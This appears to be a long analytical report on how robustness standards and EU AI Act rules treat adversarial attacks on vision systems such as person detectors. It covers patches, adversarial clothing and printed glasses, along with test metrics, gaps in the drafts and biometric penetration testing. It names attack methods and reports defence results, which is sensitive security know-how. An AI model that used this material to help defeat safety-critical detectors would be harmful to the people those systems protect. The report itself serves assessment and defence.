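1. The organisation specifies the perturbations that the system should withstand, based on its domain of use. The draft recommends a formal description of their type, variability and intensity, with reasons.
2. It sets a threshold for each robustness property and justifies it in writing. If it sets none at this stage, it must set one during development, using the system's baseline performance.
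3. It tests the finished network under each perturbation separately where possible, and then under meaningful combinations.
4. It compares the results in each part of the domain with the threshold for that part.

The simplest measure is the drop in performance. If P is a suitable score, such as accuracy or average precision, and T is the threshold, the system counts as robust when

$$P_{\text{normal}}-P_{\text{perturbed}}<T.$$

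A second measure is the failure rate. The tester alters each input in a known way and counts how often the output changes when it shouldn't. For a text classifier, the tester could swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors.

The draft contains no numerical thresholds. The organisation chooses them based on the task, the domain, the use case, and existing knowledge and good practice. This is reasonable for a document that covers applications from speech to heart monitors, since no single threshold could suit all of them. But it means two detectors can conform to the same standard with completely different thresholds.

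A limit on how far the score may drop needs to be paired with a minimum score. A detector that scores 15 on normal images can't lose more than 15 points, so it passes any test that allows a 20-point drop, even if its score falls to zero.

The draft recommends that paired normal and altered images differ only in the property under test, so that the comparison isolates the perturbation. The Fraunhofer experiments did this by comparing adversarial patches with plain grey ones, which separates the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of a person. A buyer probably cares about the total loss of performance, whereas a researcher trying to explain the attack needs to measure the two effects separately.

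### Measures that can miss an attacker

Part 3 describes several other statistical measures, some of which are poor measures of robustness to deliberate attacks. One estimates the probability that a random perturbation will break the system, then compares it with a critical probability set in advance. This works for sensor noise but not for attackers, who look for the network's weaknesses.

In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, an attacker who shifts each of n inputs by ε, choosing every direction to increase the total, changes it by εmn, where m is the size of each weight. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel out and the total typically changes by only about εm√n. The attack is therefore √n times as strong, or about 388 times for a colour image 224 pixels square. A random test would have to produce a result 388 standard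 deviations from the average to match it. Methods for simulating rare events can estimate much smaller failure probabilities than plain sampling can, but a system with a very low failure probability under random noise may still fail completely under an attack of the same size.

Another measure uses the network's uncertainty. The draft describes low entropy, meaning that the network concentrates its confidence on few answers, as a sign of robustness. The "toaster" sticker from 2017 is a counterexample. The classifier was slightly more confident in its wrong answer than it had been in the right one, so this measure would give the attacked image a better score. Uncertainty can still help detect ordinary damage such as blur, but it can't show that a confident answer is right.

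The draft recommends two further methods only for comparing networks, not for assessing their robustness in absolute terms. One estimates the smallest change that would alter a network's decision, and the other measures how sharply the network's outputs curve.

### The clause on adversarial robustness

The draft has a separate clause on measuring adversarial robustness, which is two sentences long. It says that an assessor can measure the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". In the notation of earlier sections, this is

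$$\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

where δ is the change that the attack finds. The clause names two established attacks. The Fast Gradient Sign Method is the one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, and Projected Gradient Descent is the multi-step search that Mądry and colleagues used in training. Both became standard through work on ℓ∞ noise.

The clause also mentions "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis" and ends the list with "etc". Mechanistic interpretability is normally used to study how a network works internally, and the clause doesn't explain how to attack a network with it.

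A test that follows this clause exactly could mislead. It uses only one attack strength, which can hide weaknesses that appear at others, as the ImageNet-UA experiments showed. The result can also depend on which of the two named attacks the assessor uses. An assessor who used only the one-step method would pass networks that had learned to resist it but not the multi-step search.

The measure also differs from the performance drop. A classifier that gets 20% of images wrong normally and 30% wrong under attack has a misclassification rate of 30% but a drop of 10 percentage points. The clause doesn't set a threshold or explain how to apply the rate to an object detector, which can fail by missing a person.

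This scheme suits patch attacks poorly. Each pixel in a patch can change by its full range, so an assessor can learn almost nothing about the attack's strength from the maximum pixel change. The assessor needs to specify the area, shape, position and number of patches, none of which the clause mentions. The draft also describes adversarial examples as inputs with "slight perturbations", which does not fit attacks such as a shirt covered in bright patterns.

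An assessor can also use the named attacks to test more than faint noise. Li and colleagues ran a masked version of Projected Gradient Descent for 200 steps to put a square patch on every object in an image, covering between 1% and 5% of each object's box. An assessor could do the same under Part 3 and measure the drop in average precision.

An assessor could also use the draft's category of out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns inputs from outside the intended domain. The draft's example is a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, which a tester might try on Austrian German. A tester could similarly treat people in adversarial clothing as a separate domain and measure the drop in performance there. So Part 3 gives developers enough tools to test patches and clothing properly, but it doesn't require them to use the tools for that purpose.

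### One detector, two verdicts

PBCAT trains detectors against a combination of scattered patch pieces and faint noise, and its results show how much the outcome depends on the list. Suppose a buyer of a security camera allows AP50 to drop by at most 20 points, a limit invented for this example. The table shows the drops calculated from the scores Li and colleagues reported for Faster R-CNN.

| Defence | Drop under AdvPatch | Drop under AdvTexture | Drop under AdvCaT |
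|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| Jedi | 27.9 | 85.8 | 87.4 |
| ℓ∞ training | 39.8 | 62.0 | 52.9 |
| PBCAT | 17.8 | 32.3 | 36.1 |

If AdvPatch is the only attack on the list, PBCAT's score falls from 95.4 to 77.6, a drop of 17.8, and the detector passes. None of the 13 other versions in the comparison would pass. If AdvTexture is on the list, the score falls from 92.5 to 60.2, a drop of 32.3, and the same detector fails at the same threshold.

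The two clean scores differ because Li and colleagues tested AdvPatch on photographs and the clothing attacks on computer-rendered people, with 130 background scenes reserved for evaluation. Subtracting the AdvTexture score from the clean score on photographs would give 35.2, which mixes the effect of the clothing with the difference between the image sets. With the higher AdvTexture score from their ablation, 63.3, the drop would be 29.2 and the detector would still fail.

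PBCAT passes on AdvPatch and fails on AdvTexture with a limit of 20, and the result is the same for any limit above 17.8 and up to 32.3. With a limit of 15 it fails on all three attacks, and with a limit of 40 it passes on all three. A drop of almost 40 points would be hard to defend for a security camera, but it would pass under the procedure if the organisation had set and justified a limit of 40 beforehand.

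Averaging would hide the problem, because PBCAT's average drop over the three attacks is 28.7, which would pass a limit of 30 even though the drops for both types of clothing exceed it. Adding a few more square patches to the list would probably lower the average further without helping the detector find people in adversarial clothing. Part 3 guards against this by requiring a comparison with the threshold in each part of the domain, but only if the developer first defines adversarial clothing as its own category.

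The detector passes on AdvPatch by only 2.2 points, and a longer or better search for patches could erase that margin. Longer searches did far more damage in the tests by Rao and colleagues. A certificate should therefore state the result as a "drop of 17.8 AP50 points under AdvPatch", followed by the patch size, the attack settings and the images used. Describing the detector as "robust to physical attacks" would be false by the buyer's own standard.

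### How new attacks can get onto the list

ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 describes two ways of finding perturbations, and allows for the first list being incomplete. In the top-down method, the developer breaks the domain of use into parts, such as weather, lighting and road surface for a self-driving car. In the bottom-up method, the developer collects data on failures in the field and looks for categories that nobody had identified. This method could reveal an unforeseen attack once someone has used that attack.

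The organisation must also keep testing after deployment. It regularly collects data that represents how people use the system, applies the original thresholds, and tests more often if the risk is higher. At a formal re-evaluation, it repeats the original tests and documents how the network and its domain have changed. If the network keeps learning in use, the organisation must test it on both old and new data to guard against losing earlier protection.

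Repeated tests can catch up with new attacks, whereas a certificate based on a single laboratory test would go out of date as soon as someone published one. The requirement to test combinations can also reveal weaknesses that separate tests miss. In the patch-and-noise experiments, the ViT-B/16 classifier lost 2.4 percentage points with a patch and 16.9 with a patch and Gaussian noise together. If the limit were a 10-point loss, it would pass the patch test but fail the combined one.

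Field data can miss attacks that hide people from a detector. If adversarial clothing works, the detector's log looks the same as it would for an empty street. Someone has to notice the failure another way, such as through a guard's report or a second sensor. Developers are therefore much more likely to learn of failures that cause visible damage than of successful attempts to avoid being seen. Field data also can't reveal an attack before its first use, and an attacker who values the method has a reason to use it rarely.

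The phrase "meaningful combinations" is also open to interpretation. Ten perturbations make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before the tester varies their strengths, so nobody could test every combination. A developer could reasonably test rain with darkness but not rain with an adversarial patch, because rain and darkness often occur together.

Manufacturers often convert a network to lower numerical precision before deployment so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Part 3 recommends checking whether the converted network still meets the thresholds from earlier tests. For an attack test, this means running the attack again, since the small changes in the network's calculations may create weaknesses that the original didn't have.

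The draft counts both organisational and technical measures towards robustness. A system can meet a robustness goal by recognising that something is wrong and handing control to a human operator, in which case the assessor measures how reliably it recognises the problem. This could be a sensible approach to patches, but the assessor would need to count false alarms and attack the warning system itself, because an adversarial shirt that hides the wearer may also fail to trigger a warning.

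### Safety standards for road vehicles

Safety standards for road vehicles are used to assess whether the vehicle as a whole is safe enough, starting from harm to people. They are a useful case because they explicitly distinguish accidents from attacks. Aviation has its own guidance, including work by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and a joint SAE and EUROCAE document, ARP6983/ED-324.

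ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A neural network can cause an accident without such a fault if it works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these risks, which come from inadequate specification or performance, especially in functions that rely on complex sensors to interpret the vehicle's surroundings. It applies to emergency braking and similar systems, and to driving automation levels 1 to 5.

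ISO 21448 has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. Validas' *What Is ISO 21448?* describes an unknown scenario as one that nobody considered during the design. The developer has to evaluate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios that are hazardous. This requirement does not extend to unforeseen attacks, because the standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

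There is a good technical reason to treat accidents and attacks separately. A developer can estimate the risk of unknown accidents from experience. Suppose a fleet drives d kilometres without a hazardous event from any unknown scenario, and such events occur independently at a constant rate λ per kilometre. The probability of seeing none is

$$e^{-\lambda d}.$$

The probability of seeing no events in d kilometres falls to 5% when the rate per kilometre, λ, is about 3/d. After a million kilometres without an event, a developer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below three per million kilometres, even without knowing what those events would look like.

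The calculation fails for attacks because the rate isn't constant. It may be zero for years, until someone publishes a pattern that anyone can print. Safe kilometres driven before then provide almost no evidence about the risk afterwards. Unlike bad weather, attacks can also be aimed at the places and times where the system is weakest.

The line is hard to apply to physical patterns, however. A shirt's pattern might happen to hide its wearer from a car's pedestrian detector. If the shirt's maker chose the pattern for its looks, the failure is a performance problem and belongs in the safety analysis, but if someone designed the same pattern to fool the detector, it is an attack. The car receives the same images in both cases, and the pedestrian is in the same danger. The shirt also may not count as a "cybersecurity" threat, since its wearer hasn't broken into any computer. If a carmaker has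 separate safety and security teams, each could easily expect the other to test for such patterns.

### Standards that address AI more directly

ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. Its scope covers unsafe behaviour caused by hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", which are answers that aren't good enough for the task. It doesn't mention attackers. Adversarial patches exploit output insufficiencies, so a developer could include them in the analysis, but the scope doesn't make clear whether they must.

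The specification leaves the details to each project. According to the introduction to ISO's August 2024 draft, AI has too many uses in vehicles and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The developer instead builds an assurance argument, a structured case that connects safety claims to evidence. The specification includes material on designing thresholds, virtual and physical testing, and collecting data from vehicles in use.

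In practice, the development team makes most of the important choices. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) explains that the team has to define the environmental conditions, sensor limits and situations in which the AI is meant to operate safely, and then show that the vehicle enforces those boundaries while driving. A vehicle can at least try to detect heavy fog, but "no adversarial clothing" isn't much use as a boundary because the vehicle would have to recognise the attack to enforce it. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, so it is likely to change.

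Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compared these documents with other standards for vehicles and AI in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on the risks of machine learning. Its recommendations include redundancy and robustness testing. But they conclude that existing standards don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

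ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives more general advice on AI in safety functions across industries. It classifies a system by what the AI does and by how well existing safety standards fit the technology. Pavlitska and colleagues list its six properties for vehicle cameras: specificability, generalisation, domain shift, robustness, diversity and confidence. Attacks could come under robustness, but they aren't listed separately. A technical report sets no requirements, so the developer again chooses the tests.

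UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, addresses attacks more explicitly. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a problem with neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Developers therefore have to address attacks in the safety case and can't leave them entirely to the security team. But this requirement isn't a fixed test. The developer proposes the evidence, and the result depends on whether the reviewer knows which attacks are missing.

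### Combining safety and attack analysis

Pavlitska and colleagues propose analysing accidents and attacks together by combining two existing procedures. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 rates how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver could prevent it. The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for vehicles, rates an attack's impact and feasibility. Both analyses start from the same description of the camera system, so the safety and security teams are at least assessing the same system.

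They apply this to a sticker on a vehicle that makes another car's network see an empty road. They rate the impact as high because the cars could crash, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the overall risk as high. In the hazard analysis, they note that a vehicle at automation level 4 or above can't rely on a driver to take over when an attack fools its network.

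This approach would help with the shirt in the earlier example, since both teams would have to consider it. Feasibility is also a better measure than past frequency for an attack that nobody has used yet. But the ratings are expert judgements, and they can change quickly. A sticker that takes a specialist months to design becomes much easier to use once someone posts a printable copy.

For the sticker attack, they recommend physical robustness and adversarial training. Neither recommendation specifies which stickers to train on, how large they may be, or which others to keep for testing. A developer could train on small square patches, record the risk as treated, and still have a detector that misses people wearing adversarial clothing.

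## What do AI law and cybersecurity standards require about deliberate attacks?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to protect high-risk AI systems against deliberate attacks, and it names adversarial examples specifically. But it doesn't specify which attacks a system must withstand, how large they can be, or how well the system has to perform against them. Lawmakers left those details to European standards, most of which are unfinished.

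### What Article 15 requires

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The article treats the last two separately:

- Robustness (paragraph 4) means being as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.
- Cybersecurity (paragraph 5) means resisting attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how the system is used, what it outputs or how well it performs. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack. One kind is inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act labels "adversarial examples or model evasion".

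Under the Act, what researchers call adversarial robustness is therefore mostly a cybersecurity matter. A shirt that hides its wearer from a vision system falls under paragraph 4 if the effect is accidental and paragraph 5 if it is deliberate. The same provider is responsible for both, so its safety and security teams can't easily leave such cases to each other.

Paragraph 5 sets no limit on the size or type of change, so it covers patches, warps and clothing as well as faint noise, and even attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, the measures only have to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and the Act doesn't explain how to judge whether they are. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object that Article 15 sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds.

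Article 13 could help buyers because it also requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. A provider should therefore disclose that printed glasses defeat its face recognition system if it knows this, but it has much less to disclose if it never tried such glasses.

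### Which vision systems have to comply, and when

Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is, or is part of, a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition, and certain uses in areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers the products. An AI system that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

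The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended these rules in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table shows how the amended rules would probably apply to five vision systems.

| Vision system | Status under the AI Act | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|
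| Face recognition that picks people out of a crowd | High-risk use | From 2 December 2027 |
| Scan-reading software that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment | High-risk product | From 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that stops a factory machine when someone gets too close | High-risk, but regulated through machinery law | Not directly; matching machinery rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |
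| Pedestrian detector in a car | High-risk, but regulated through vehicle law | Not directly; no fixed date for matching rules |
| Camera that counts customers in a shop | Probably not high-risk | Never |

Much of the research on attacks against detectors concerns cars and surveillance cameras, but Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and covers only some surveillance cameras. A camera that detects people without identifying them isn't a biometric identification system, so it is high-risk only if its particular use is on the list of high-risk uses or it serves as a safety component.

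The amendment could narrow Article 15 further for products. By August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. A system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the relevant conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. According to the EU, this holds only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements, so the declaration should still deal with adversarial examples. But a general product-security assessor may know much less about adversarial examples, such as patterned shirts, than about software flaws.

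The high-risk rules exempt systems already on sale before 2 December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. For example, a provider that sells one unit of a face recognition model before that date can keep selling identical units afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

This could discourage providers from fixing weaknesses. Suppose a researcher publishes a new attack in 2029, and a provider wants to retrain an exempt model to resist it. If retraining counts as a significant design change, the provider would have to make the whole system comply with the Act, which it wouldn't have to do if it left the weakness alone. It isn't clear whether retraining would count, and that probably depends on how much the model changes.

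### How following a standard creates a presumption of conformity

Providers can show compliance by following a harmonised standard, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a translation of legal requirements into technical specifications. For the AI Act, the process works like this:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard.
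2. A joint committee prepares a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. This stage is the enquiry.
3. The Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. If a provider follows the standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

An authority can still rebut the presumption by showing that a system breaks the law. A provider can also demonstrate compliance without following the standard, but then it has to make the whole case itself.

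For biometric systems, the standard also affects who does the assessment. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can choose to assess its own system. Without them, an outside body has to do it. If the standard requires tests against only a narrow range of attacks, a face recognition company could therefore run those tests, approve its own product and benefit from the presumption of conformity without an independent expert checking whether printed glasses fool the system.

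The Commission requested harmonised standards in May 2023. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had been published, and it concerns quality management.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, is meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It covers high-risk systems of every type. The draft went to the enquiry stage in May 2026 and could change before publication.

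The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected input, which leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Its example is artificial noise that misleads an image recognition system. The definition doesn't specify how to measure "small", so whether it covers a patch depends on the measure used. A patch that covers 2% of an image is small by area, but its largest change to a pixel value and its ℓ2 norm can both be greater than those of standard adversarial noise.

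Adversarial clothing fits even less well, because the change can be large even when measured by area. The posters that detectors report as STOP signs are even harder to classify, because the attacker adds a new object to the scene instead of altering a real sign. A tester would have to decide what the "expected" input was before measuring the change.

The draft also defines model evasion as an attack that can alter an AI system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs. This definition has no size limit, so it includes patches and clothing. The draft's scope also mentions inputs designed to cause mistakes, in almost the same words as the Act, so the most sensible reading is that the draft covers patches. But a note to the narrower definition ties "adversarial attacks" to adversarial examples, and the testing clause is headed "Adversarial testing". A developer wanting to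 avoid testing patches could therefore argue that the clause requires testing only small perturbations. Removing the word "small", or adding a sticker as a second example, would prevent that argument.

The draft's table of contents suggests a sensible overall procedure. The provider identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, selects measures against them, and tests the result. There are separate headings for:

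- identifying the relevant adversarial attacks;
- designing and running the tests;
- assumptions about what the attacker knows;
- composite and red-team testing (in a red-team test, people try to break the system as an attacker would);
- acceptance criteria, which determine whether the system passes.

These subjects are worth covering. For example, tests of clothing designed against a specific detector showed that the attacker's knowledge matters a great deal.

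The testing clause is unlikely to contain much detail about any particular kind of system, though. The headings on choosing attacks, designing tests and attacker knowledge all begin on page 38 of the draft, as does the next topic, confidentiality testing. The acceptance criteria and the following clause both begin on page 39. That leaves little room for a list of patch sizes or minimum scores for object detectors, so the provider will probably have to choose these itself. The draft promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but these could still let the provider set the threshold.

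CEN-CENELEC say the draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". It aims for proportionate protection in line with the state of the art. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense because no known defence stops every adversarial shirt, but it also means that a certificate based on this standard couldn't truthfully promise protection against all attacks.

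A faster approval process could make flaws in the draft harder to correct in time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then addresses the enquiry comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a comment about the word "small" might not lead to a change until the second edition, when providers would already be relying on the first.

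### The missing robustness standard

The standard for the robustness part of Article 15 is much less advanced. It belongs to the prEN 18229 series, the AI trustworthiness framework, which originally had two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body DIN, gives 15 May 2025 as the start date of the original Part 2 project.

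The committee later reorganised the series. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards portal, showed logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with no part on accuracy or robustness. New projects for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, began on 4 August 2026. DIN lists no draft for Part 5.

A search for the robustness standard can still easily lead to the wrong document. One DIN page lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below describes transparency. The page also lists a draft for January 2027, which a reader could mistake for a robustness draft.

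Work on Part 5 began only 16 months before the duties for high-risk uses take effect. It will go faster if the committee can reuse work from the old Part 2, but the earlier delays make it doubtful that the standard will be finished in time. Without it, providers still have to meet Article 15, but have no harmonised standard for its robustness requirements. A separate standard on computer vision is in development, but it covers how to evaluate accuracy.

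### Robust to what?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic than missing documents. They say that anyone who claims a system is robust has to answer two questions, robustness "of what" and robustness "to what". The first is which part of the system's performance must stay stable. A shop might accept false alarms from a shoplifter detector as long as it catches most shoplifters, so the important figure is the share it catches. A measure that combines missed shoplifters with false alarms could hide a fall in that share.

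The second question is which changes the system must withstand. The answer depends on the system's intended use, its data and its type of model. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One tested a kidney cancer classifier with six attack methods, each at three strengths. The other tested a tuberculosis classifier, trained on chest X-rays from a hospital in China, on X-rays from the United States. Both studies used the same score, but only the first measured resistance to attacks, and only the second measured performance on patients from another country.

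They propose standards in layers:

- General standards would set common principles and terms for all AI systems.
- Standards for each field would list the changes that matter there, explain their causes and suggest defences.
- A public repository would collect recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, along with their limitations. The standards organisations would maintain it, and providers could suggest new methods and share their experience.

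For security cameras, the second layer could list patches and clothing as well as rain and darkness. The third layer could add a new clothing attack soon after the attack is published, without waiting for a revision of the standard.

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, however, prefers a small number of requirements that apply across AI systems, with extra rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. It also wants these requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to use in practice. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They argue that the Commission's request to the standards organisations supports their position, since it calls for verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options.

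General rules don't go out of date. If the committee had fixed a list of attacks when the Commission made its request in May 2023, it would have left out the less restricted clothing attack from 2025. With a fixed list, developers would also know exactly what to train on, so they could pass the test without making their systems much safer against other attacks. The legal duty in Article 15 doesn't have this problem because it isn't tied to any particular method of attack.

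The best solution is probably to keep the legal duty general and make the tests specific. A judge or regulator can apply a broad duty to a new attack, but "resist attempts to alter outputs" is too vague for an engineer to test. The layered proposal allows for both. Its weak point is the repository, because contributions from providers would be "only informative", so a company could ignore an attack that someone had added. Providers also have little reason to suggest attacks that defeat their own products. Independent researchers would need a way to add attacks, and the standard would have to make providers test against the current list or explain why an attack doesn't apply.

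### Who has to look for new attacks?

The AI Act makes the provider mainly responsible for keeping the list of attacks current. The provider must analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and use what it learns to update the analysis. The Act sets no fixed interval for reviewing this analysis. The 2026 amendment dropped a planned compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

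Vehicle rules are stricter about timing. UN Regulation 155, which many countries apply when they approve new vehicle types, requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system. Manufacturers must monitor for new attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, and check whether their defences still work. At least once a year, they must report the results to the approval authority or its technical service, including relevant information about new attacks. The management system's certificate is valid for at most three years.

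ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, requires an organisation to collect information about threats from inside and outside the company, decide which reports are relevant and analyse the weaknesses identified. Monitoring is continual, but the standard sets no schedule for it.

The annual report is useful only if adversarial patches count as cyberattacks. The regulation's annex of example threats mostly covers areas such as communication channels, software updates and connections to outside systems. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant threats, which could include a poster that a car's vision system classifies as a STOP sign. But a security team used to looking for hackers may not follow computer vision research, so its report could look complete without mentioning printed attacks.

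ETSI, a third European standards organisation, has a more general standard for AI security, EN 304 223. It makes developers and the organisations that operate AI systems responsible for analysing threats, with regular reviews that cover attacks specific to AI. It also recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and repeating the security tests. Repeating the tests is useful for vision systems because retraining against one attack can weaken protection against another. But new attacks can appear even when the model hasn't changed, so testing only after updates isn't enough.

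Two other documents help people identify attacks but don't oblige anyone to search for new ones. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, and prEN 18282 still cited it as a draft in May 2026. AI 100-2, a voluntary taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers physical attacks such as printed glasses and altered road signs. NIST published editions in January 2024 and March 2025, so the taxonomy can change faster than most standards.

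| Document | Who looks for new attacks | How often |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Throughout the system's life, with no fixed interval |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturer | Continually, with a report at least once a year |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Organisation developing the vehicle or part | Continually, with no fixed interval |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developer and operator | At regular reviews; retesting recommended after major updates |
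| ISO/IEC 27090 | No one in particular | No fixed interval |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NIST, when it revises the taxonomy | No fixed interval; editions in 2024 and 2025 |

Where these rules require a search for new attacks, the duty falls mainly on the companies that make or run the system. This is reasonable because they know the system best and can fix it, but finding a new attack may mean expensive retraining, which gives them an incentive not to search thoroughly. Of the six documents, only UN Regulation 155 combines a binding duty to look for new attacks with a fixed deadline for reporting the results to someone outside the company. A similar rule for security cameras could require companies to search for published attacks on detectors every year and send the assessor the results, with reasons for any attack they decided not to test.

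## How can an assessor test for attacks that nobody has listed?

An assessor can measure how a vision system handles families of attack that its developer didn't prepare for, though not attacks that nobody has invented. The assessor withholds whole families from the developer, attacks the finished system with them and reports the worst result. A bad result disproves a claim of general robustness, but a good result doesn't establish it, because an untested family could still succeed.

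Testers of face and fingerprint recognition have scored systems by kind of attack for years, so their methods are a good place to start.

### How biometric tests score each kind of attack

People may try to fool a face recognition system that opens bank accounts by holding up a photograph, replaying a video or wearing a mask. Many systems have a component that tries to detect these presentation attacks. ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is the standard for testing this component.

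The standard sorts fakes into species. A species contains all the fakes made with one recipe from different people's features, such as fake fingerprints in the same material with different ridge patterns. The tester calculates an error rate for each species s, called APCER, and a false alarm rate for genuine users, called BPCER:

$$\mathrm{APCER}(s)=\frac{\text{attacks of species } s \text{ accepted as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of species } s},\qquad \mathrm{BPCER}=\frac{\text{genuine users flagged as attacks}}{\text{all genuine users}}$$

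The tester can then report the most successful species among those within reach of a given attacker:

$$\mathrm{APCER}_{AP}=\max_{s\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathrm{APCER}(s)$$

The set A contains the species within a certain attack potential, which depends on the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation.

ISO/IEC use an example to show why each attack species needs its own score. A tester presents each of ten species 100 times to two systems. System 1 catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 catches 85% of the attacks from each species. System 1 has the better average, but anyone who learns about the tenth species can get past it every time. Its error rate on its worst species is 100%, against 15% for System 2. System 1 would be the better choice only if something else stopped attackers from using the tenth species.

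The standard describes several limits of such tests. Any material that can hold a ridge pattern could make a fake fingerprint, and the material's age, thickness, moisture and temperature can all affect detection, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of species. A proper statistical test of them would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the error rates still wouldn't apply to a new material. A more skilled tester might also get higher error rates with the same species, and another laboratory might not be able to reproduce the results.

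### Attacks that the evaluator has to invent

ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) goes a step further in its third part, ISO/IEC 19989-3. It separates two kinds of testing:

- In functional testing, the evaluator normally uses standard fakes, which a certification body or technical community has specified, and measures error rates to check that detection works as the developer described.
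- In penetration testing, the evaluator has to create fakes outside the standard set and use them to look for weaknesses. This part isn't statistical. The evaluator continues until the results justify the level of confidence that the evaluation requires.

ISO/IEC state that functional testing "cannot prove that no vulnerabilities exist". Penetration testing can't prove this either, but it is the closest these standards come to a test for unlisted attacks, because the developer can't train on a fake that doesn't exist yet. The result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill and imagination.

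The evaluator also rates how much effort a successful attack takes. According to the contents list from DIN, an annex to ISO/IEC 19989-3 gives example ratings for a simple system with no attack detection and for fingerprint readers with ordinary and advanced detection. An early working draft from CEN includes a points system for such ratings, adapted from a method for rating attacks on smartcards. It covers injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds fake images directly into the software. The table lists some of the point values.

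| Effort | Points for devising the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than 7 days | 3 | 6 |
| Less than 25 days | 6 | 8 |
| Skilled attacker | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 |

Suppose an expert takes five days to devise an attack, and a skilled person can then repeat it in an afternoon. The attack scores 3 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 13 points for time and expertise, and the evaluator adds more for other criteria, such as inside knowledge of the product. If the expert publishes the attack, the next attacker has almost nothing left to devise, so the score for time and expertise drops to about 5.

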